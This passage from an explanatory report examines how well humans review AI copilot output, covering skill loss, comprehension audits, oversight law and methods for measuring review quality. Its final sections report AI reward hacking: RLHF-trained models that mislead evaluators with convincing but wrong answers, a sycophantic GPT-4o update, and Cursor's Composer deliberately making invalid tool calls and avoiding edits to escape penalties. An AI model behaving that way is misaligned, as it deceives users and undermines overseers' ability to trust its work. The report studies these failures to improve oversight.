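A plausible explanation is that people learn from the parts of a task they do themselves, so an assistant that explains can help while one that supplies answers does harm. Fan considers this explanation strong but not established, because researchers have randomised what the assistant offers, not how much thinking people do. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), for example, people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. Those who asked may have been weaker at puzzles from the start.

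Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, and many participants were students. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

### Losing a skill already learned

Experienced professionals face a different risk, that of losing skills they no longer practise. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and, in some clinics, AI marks possible growths on the screen. Because this AI doesn't draft anything, the results apply only indirectly to people who review a copilot's work.

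*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain part of the drop.

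A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
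| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it. But the uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people go back to working without AI.

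There is little evidence on checking itself. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims with AI help. They did better with the AI, but their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it fell over the weeks. The study had no comparison group without AI, so practice effects or fatigue could be involved. The paper also cites research on airline pilots, who lost some of the flying skills they rarely practised, especially cognitive skills such as navigation and recalling procedures.

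### Which skills reviewers still need

Losing a skill matters less if nobody needs it. Once software has tested every payment date, a developer no longer needs to know how to calculate them by hand. Reviewing may also teach other skills, such as judging a design or stating a requirement clearly. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes the issue as a choice about which skills to keep and which to hand over.

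Newman and colleagues' survey partly supports this view. Most developers said their reviews now focus more on design and intent, which gives them more practice at both. But 50% agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. These are opinions, and none of the experiments above followed reviewers long enough to see whether they became better judges of design.

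The trial with Trio counts against the claim that old skills no longer matter, because the largest loss was in debugging. The developer in the billing example needed that skill to spot the wrong dates in code that had passed its tests. Someone who knew only that "monthly billing" was the right approach would have approved the code. A team can reasonably let a skill lapse if another reliable check catches the same mistakes.

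The copilot can also do the reviewing. Fan cites a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation. A junior developer could write the date rule first and then ask the AI to criticise it. This would take longer, but the developer would get the practice. Teams could reserve a few tasks for this and use the copilot normally for the rest.

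### Comprehension audits

A company could check whether its staff still understand their work by asking them to explain it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes such audits for the leading AI companies. Three of these companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

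An audit resembles an oral exam, and its subject is the team's understanding rather than the quality of the code:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs.
2. They study the work, then call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.
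4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. At least one person has to understand each important part, but nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does if the whole field doesn't know.

After a failure, the company has to stop releasing anything that depends on the work until the team has corrected the shortcoming. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything.

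The number of audits needed depends on how common poor understanding is. If a share f of the work would fail, the number of random audits that gives a probability c of finding at least one failure is:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f), rounded up

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits give a 58% chance, and the company needs 90 to reach 99%. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend also using warning signs when failures are rare.

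No company has tried these audits yet, and the grading criteria are untested. A pass would be limited evidence that a team reviews well, since someone can explain a design correctly and still overlook a wrong date in the code. The method still has an advantage over counting approvals, because a developer who clicked "approve" without reading would struggle to explain why the billing code starts from the joining date.

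To show that attention is declining, Bodkin and colleagues analysed public code from 224 organisations with AI projects, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters to June 2026. In both periods, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate for those with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the researchers weighted each contributor equally. For accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% among projects active throughout.

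The change is clearer in reviewers' comments. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on pull requests with signs of AI use, and 46% as many on those without. They seem to have been spreading about the same effort over nearly three times as much code. Regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code, so by a rough calculation each contributor's work received between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments as before.

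### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act regulates human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Most copilots that draft code or emails fall outside this category. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main rule. Providers must build a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
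- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 puts duties on the company that makes the system, not on the reviewer personally. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank could breach this rule by assigning oversight to a clerk who isn't allowed to overturn the AI's credit decisions.

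Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. ChatGPT's faulty recommendations misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says there is no clear standard for deciding when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU (2026) gives "implementation challenges" as the reason for amending the Act.

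### What American lawyers and clinicians must do

In the United States, a lawyer's duty to review is personal. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing vouches that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it. The court in *Mata v. Avianca* based its penalty on this rule, which applied to the lawyer Peter LoDuca because he had signed, even though he hadn't used ChatGPT.

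The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. It is advisory, since each state sets its own rules. According to the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate does not have to read every remaining contract. This resembles Lijo's calculation of how many clean drafts justify a lighter check, although the opinion gives no number. For court filings, lawyers must check the citations and correct any errors. Senior lawyers must also set clear policies on AI and make sure staff follow them.

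Later court rules have generally kept responsibility with whoever files the document. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in effect since January 2025, allows lawyers to use AI without disclosing it in their filings but holds them accountable for the final product. Some individual judges require more, such as a statement that AI was used or a certificate that a person has checked the citations. A certificate may remind a lawyer to check, but it adds little to the duty the lawyer already takes on by signing the filing, and courts continue to find false citations.

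Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover administrative messages, such as those about appointments or bills.

The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, but it doesn't specify how carefully. In the patient message experiment, at least seven of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. Under the California law, a physician who had read such a draft could send it without a disclaimer telling the patient that AI had written it. A clinic that relies on the exemption should therefore find out how many errors its clinicians catch.

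### The moral crumple zone

A rule that makes the reviewer responsible can be unfair if the reviewer couldn't have prevented the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator who had little control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

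An employer can save money by giving a reviewer too little information or time, while the reviewer takes the blame for any errors. This could happen to a clinician who signs an AI scribe's note after the product has deleted the recording, or to a developer who has ten minutes to approve thousands of lines of code.

The objection doesn't excuse every reviewer. Schwartz and LoDuca could have looked up the cases they cited, and Avianca's lawyers had warned them that something was wrong. Responsibility should depend on whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to find the mistake and stop the work from going out.

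Holding people responsible may make them check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1990s experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. This is a good reason to name a reviewer who has the means to check. But even an accountable reviewer can't check against a recording that has been deleted, and one with too little time may approve less work or hide how little they read.

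Another reply is to place the consequences on the organisation. In a comprehension audit, the team as a whole is responsible for understanding, and releases are paused if it fails. Bodkin and colleagues would also bar the company from disciplining individuals or marking them down in performance reviews. This should reduce scapegoating, but co-workers would still know whose answers had held up a release, and the company would have to hold its own managers to the rule.

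The EU's approach offers a third reply, because it obliges the employer to provide the conditions for review. If an employer assigns oversight to someone without the authority or support to do it, it has broken the rule, whatever that person signed. But Article 26 doesn't specify how much time counts as "necessary support", so an employer could train its reviewers well and still give them an impossible workload.

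Employers can make the division of blame clearer by recording what source material each reviewer had, how much time they were given and which parts they were asked to check. Reviewers also need to be able to refuse to approve work they haven't checked. If a developer who has only ten minutes can write "I checked the payment rule but not the other files", the manager has to find another reviewer or accept personal responsibility for the remaining risk.

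## Testing whether review works, and learning from corrections

A reviewer can record exactly what they checked and still miss a mistake in it. To learn how often this happens, an organisation needs a count of mistakes that doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing them. It can plant known errors, have someone else recheck approved work, or compare what two reviewers find independently.

### Planted errors

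Suppose a company plants 20 errors in drafts and its reviewers find 13. They have detected 65%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. If the company planted 100 and they found 65, the range would narrow to 55% to 74%. For comparison, *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review that put the average detection rate for inspections of code and design documents at 57%.

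Each error should go in a different document if possible. A tired reviewer may miss all five errors in one report, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to five. A standard correction is:

effective number of errors = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of planted errors, m is the number in each document, and r is the correlation between results in the same document. With 20 errors in four documents and a correlation of 0.3, the test gives only about as much information as nine independent errors, and the range widens to between 34% and 87%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a result about AI code review that looked significant when the analysis treated grouped runs as independent (p = 0.017), but not when it stopped doing so (p = 0.0625).

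The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many mistakes reviewers missed. If the same reviewers corrected 26 real mistakes, there were probably about 40 in total (26/0.65), and they missed about 14. At the ends of the 43% to 82% range, they would have missed about 34 or 6.

Planting errors works only if they are as hard to find as the real ones. Litvak's first set was so easy that the AI models quickly reached the top of the scale, and making it harder meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The planted errors also need to include each type of mistake in the same proportion as real work does. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong statements and 30% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of each would show 55% detection, but if four out of five real mistakes are omissions, reviewers catch only 40% of real mistakes. Mistakes that escaped in the past, such as the wrong March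 payment date, make good models for planted ones because reviewers have already missed them.

### Planting errors in live work

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment knew that the patients were fictitious, so they may have read less or more carefully than usual. Planting errors in live work avoids that problem, but a wrong dose in a real patient's note could harm the patient if the reviewer misses it.

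An organisation that plants errors in live drafts needs, at a minimum, a system that stops each draft after approval and restores the correct version before anyone can act on it. It should test that system first. If approval takes effect at once, as when a signed note becomes visible to every clinician in a hospital, it should plant the errors in copies of old cases instead.

Staff should know that planted errors exist, but not where they are. Otherwise the first person to discover one may reasonably feel tricked, and colleagues may stop reporting real faults because they assume each one is a test. Managers should also avoid ranking people by their results, because a reviewer who catches 65% of errors in the long run still has a 12% chance of finding ten or fewer out of 20 planted errors.

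Planting too many errors changes the behaviour the company wants to measure. If the copilot is wrong in 1% of drafts and the company plants errors in another 10%, reviewers encounter errors 11 times as often as before. They may become more alert, which is useful during the test but makes the result overstate how well they catch errors in ordinary work.

### Re-auditing approved work

In a blind re-audit, a second person checks a random sample of approved work without knowing who approved it or what they concluded. Lijo recommends this for comparing work done with and without AI, and would also not tell the auditor which work used AI.

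Suppose a company approves 4,000 drafts a month, re-audits 200 of them and finds mistakes in six. The escaped defect rate is 3%, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 6.4%. About 120 faulty drafts pass review each month, though the number could be from 55 to 255. If reviewers corrected faults in another 240 drafts that month, they caught roughly two thirds of the faulty ones.

Small differences take far more work to detect. To reliably distinguish a 3% rate with the copilot from a 2% rate without it, the company would have to audit about 3,800 drafts of each kind. Few teams can audit that many, so most will learn whether review is failing badly but not whether it has become slightly worse.

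The auditors also need a written standard, because the result depends heavily on how strict they are, as it did with the AI scribes' notes. Lijo's practical definition of a defect is anything the owner of the task would send back.

Auditors also miss faulty drafts. If they catch only 65% of them, the six they found imply about nine in the sample and an escaped defect rate of 4.6%. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for cases where inspectors miss defects and nobody recorded which defects both inspectors found. Keeping that record should make the estimate more precise, and it allows a simpler method.

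### Comparing two reviewers

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* traces the method's use in software inspection back to 1992.

Two reviewers read the same draft separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six of these coincide. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so they probably find about half of all errors, and their ten suggest a total of 20:

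estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6, or 16, which leaves four. With small numbers, El-Emam and Laitenberger prefer a version by Chapman, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

(13 × 11 / 7) − 1 = 19.4

Chapman's version also works when the reviewers find no errors in common, a case in which the standard formula would divide by zero. By the usual formula for its uncertainty, the true total could be from 16 to about 25, so the reviewers may have missed no errors or as many as nine.

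The method assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first one caught than an error the first one missed. In practice, both reviewers find the obvious errors and miss some of the others. Suppose the draft also has ten omissions that neither reviewer thinks to look for. Their counts stay at 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate stays at 20, but the draft actually has 30 errors, of which 14 remain.

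El-Emam and Laitenberger measured this effect by simulating inspections of documents with 30 defects. When all the defects were easy to find and the two inspectors were equally good, Chapman's estimate was typically 3% too low. When 10 of the 30 were hard to find, it was a third too low, and when 20 were hard to find, it was more than half too low.

Reviewers who divide the work can cause the opposite error. If one looks for security flaws and the other for wrong calculations, they might have only two findings in common, and the simple formula would give a total of 60.

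El-Emam and Laitenberger still recommend Chapman's version for deciding whether to inspect a document again, because it generally did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. But the resulting decisions were often less than 70% accurate. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, an earlier test on data from real inspections, found no version accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. So a high estimate is a good reason to inspect the document again, but reviewers have little reason to stop just because the estimate is low.

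AI makes a second reading easy to get, but two readings by the same model miss many of the same errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two reviews by the same model caught 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by another company's caught 56.7%. Based on a rough calculation from the overlaps Song reports, the two-reviewer formula would estimate a total of about 71 errors from the first pair and 103 from the second. The mixed pair may also have caught more because the second company's model was a better reviewer, since two reviews by that model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

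More readings don't solve the problem. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), 20 readings by models from three families caught only 48.2% of the faulty programs that had passed their visible tests. They also flagged 36% of the correct programs.

### Indicators that mislead

Organisations often watch figures that their software already collects. Each can improve for a good reason or a bad one.

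| Change | Welcome explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept more drafts | The drafts are better | Reviewers trust the copilot too much |
| Edit distance falls | The drafts need fewer repairs | Reviewers overlook mistakes |
| Reviews get shorter | Links to sources make checking quicker | Reviewers skip the difficult parts |
| More approvals have no comment | Authors fix faults before asking for a review | Reviewers approve work they haven't read |

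The acceptance rate also depends on which suggestions the copilot shows. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trained its Tab model to withhold suggestions that programmers would probably reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). They benefited from fewer distractions, but neither figure measures whether the accepted code was correct.

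Even records of rejections can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to this kind of training, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who checks the suggestion carefully may therefore be recorded as rejecting it.

Edit distance has the same weakness as HTER in translation, since a small edit can correct a serious mistake. These figures are more useful for choosing what to audit. If one team's acceptance rate jumps from 30% to 60% in a month, it makes sense to check its approved work first.

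### How corrections train the copilot

Accepted, edited and rejected drafts can also change what the copilot produces next. The simplest way leaves the model itself alone and adds to its instructions. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, described an early method that works like this:

1. The user gives the copilot a document to summarise or notes to turn into an email.
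2. The copilot finds the most similar earlier tasks and combines the preferences it inferred from them, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. It writes a draft with that description in its prompt, and the user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are substantial, the model works out what preference would explain them. If there are few or none, it keeps the description it used.
5. It stores the result for later tasks.

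Over 200 tasks, learning from corrections reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a copilot that learned nothing. In most of the testing, GPT-4 simulated the user by editing drafts to fit preferences the researchers had chosen. In a small check with three people, 60% of the drafts needed no edits, compared with 76.7% when the copilot knew the preferences from the start.

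Users can read and correct the stored description, which is a useful safeguard. If a manager kept changing "divided by 12" to "divided by months of trading", the copilot could learn that rule and the manager could check that it was learned correctly. But Gao and colleagues' method treats a draft with no edits as a success, so when a user overlooks a mistake, the method treats the preference that produced it as correct.

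Makers of coding tools go further and retrain the model. They use reinforcement learning, which gives each output a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In September 2025 Cursor gave a simplified example of its reward for Tab: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

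0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor could release a new version and collect responses to it within two hours.

By March 2026, Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version every five hours. In one comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

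GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would start training on individual Copilot users' data in April unless they opted out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). The data include outputs that users accept or modify and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Business plans are exempt, so this training doesn't normally include a company's corrections. As evidence that such data help, GitHub cites higher acceptance rates after training on Microsoft employees' work, but acceptance rates can also rise when people check less.

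### When training rewards what looks right

A model that learns from approval gets the same reward for a mistake no one notices as for a correct answer. Suppose a copilot makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 drafts, half of them obvious and half subtle. If reviewers catch 95% of the obvious mistakes and 35% of the subtle ones, they catch 65 and miss 35.

Training the copilot on reviewers' decisions penalises obvious mistakes most. If it removed all of these and left the subtle ones, the copilot's error rate would halve from 10% to 5%, but reviewers would still miss about 32 mistakes. They would catch only 35% of the remaining mistakes, and might check less closely after a long run of good drafts. This can happen without any intent to deceive on the model's part.

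Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts people's ratings. The researchers had people judge answers from models before and after this training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test.

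| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, predicted verdicts of careful evaluators | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On the questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The researchers had noticed that people wrote only two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model for passing simple tests. The trained model's faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read.

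The evaluators worked at least as hard on programs from the trained model. They spent slightly longer on each one (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A manager tracking only review time would therefore not have noticed a problem.

These models were small and are now old, and the time limits were tight, so the percentages don't apply to current copilots. But training any product on acceptance without checking whether the accepted work was right creates the same incentive.

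### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

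Before the release, automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A company piloting a new copilot could easily make the same choice if staff like it and one experienced reviewer has doubts but no data to support them.

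OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' judgement and block releases over such problems even when user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Better training signals

The most direct remedy is to reward correctness instead of approval. When Wen and colleagues did this, the model got more answers right and its wrong answers misled people far less often. But they used questions with known answers and programs with thorough tests, which most professional work lacks. A company can get closer to rewarding correctness by training on work that has passed a blind re-audit, as long as it keeps some audited drafts out of the training data to test the trained model.

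Waiting longer before giving the reward also helps. Code that is still in the project a month later is better evidence than a click on "accept", because a colleague has had time to find fault with it. This evidence is still incomplete, because the faulty billing code could have stayed in place from June until the following March without charging anyone on the wrong day.

Any reward can have unforeseen gaps. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool request, such as a command that couldn't run. Composer learned to make them deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a penalty. It later put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor fixed the first problem by penalising invalid requests and caught the second by monitoring how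 often the model edited code.

Companies also have to keep their tests of reviewers out of the copilot's training data. Otherwise, when a reviewer approves a draft with a planted error, the system may record the error as an example of good work. Mistakes found in a re-audit are more useful for improving the copilot. Even a company that can't retrain its copilot can add a rule about such a mistake to the copilot's instructions, then plant a similar one a few months later to see whether reviewers catch it.
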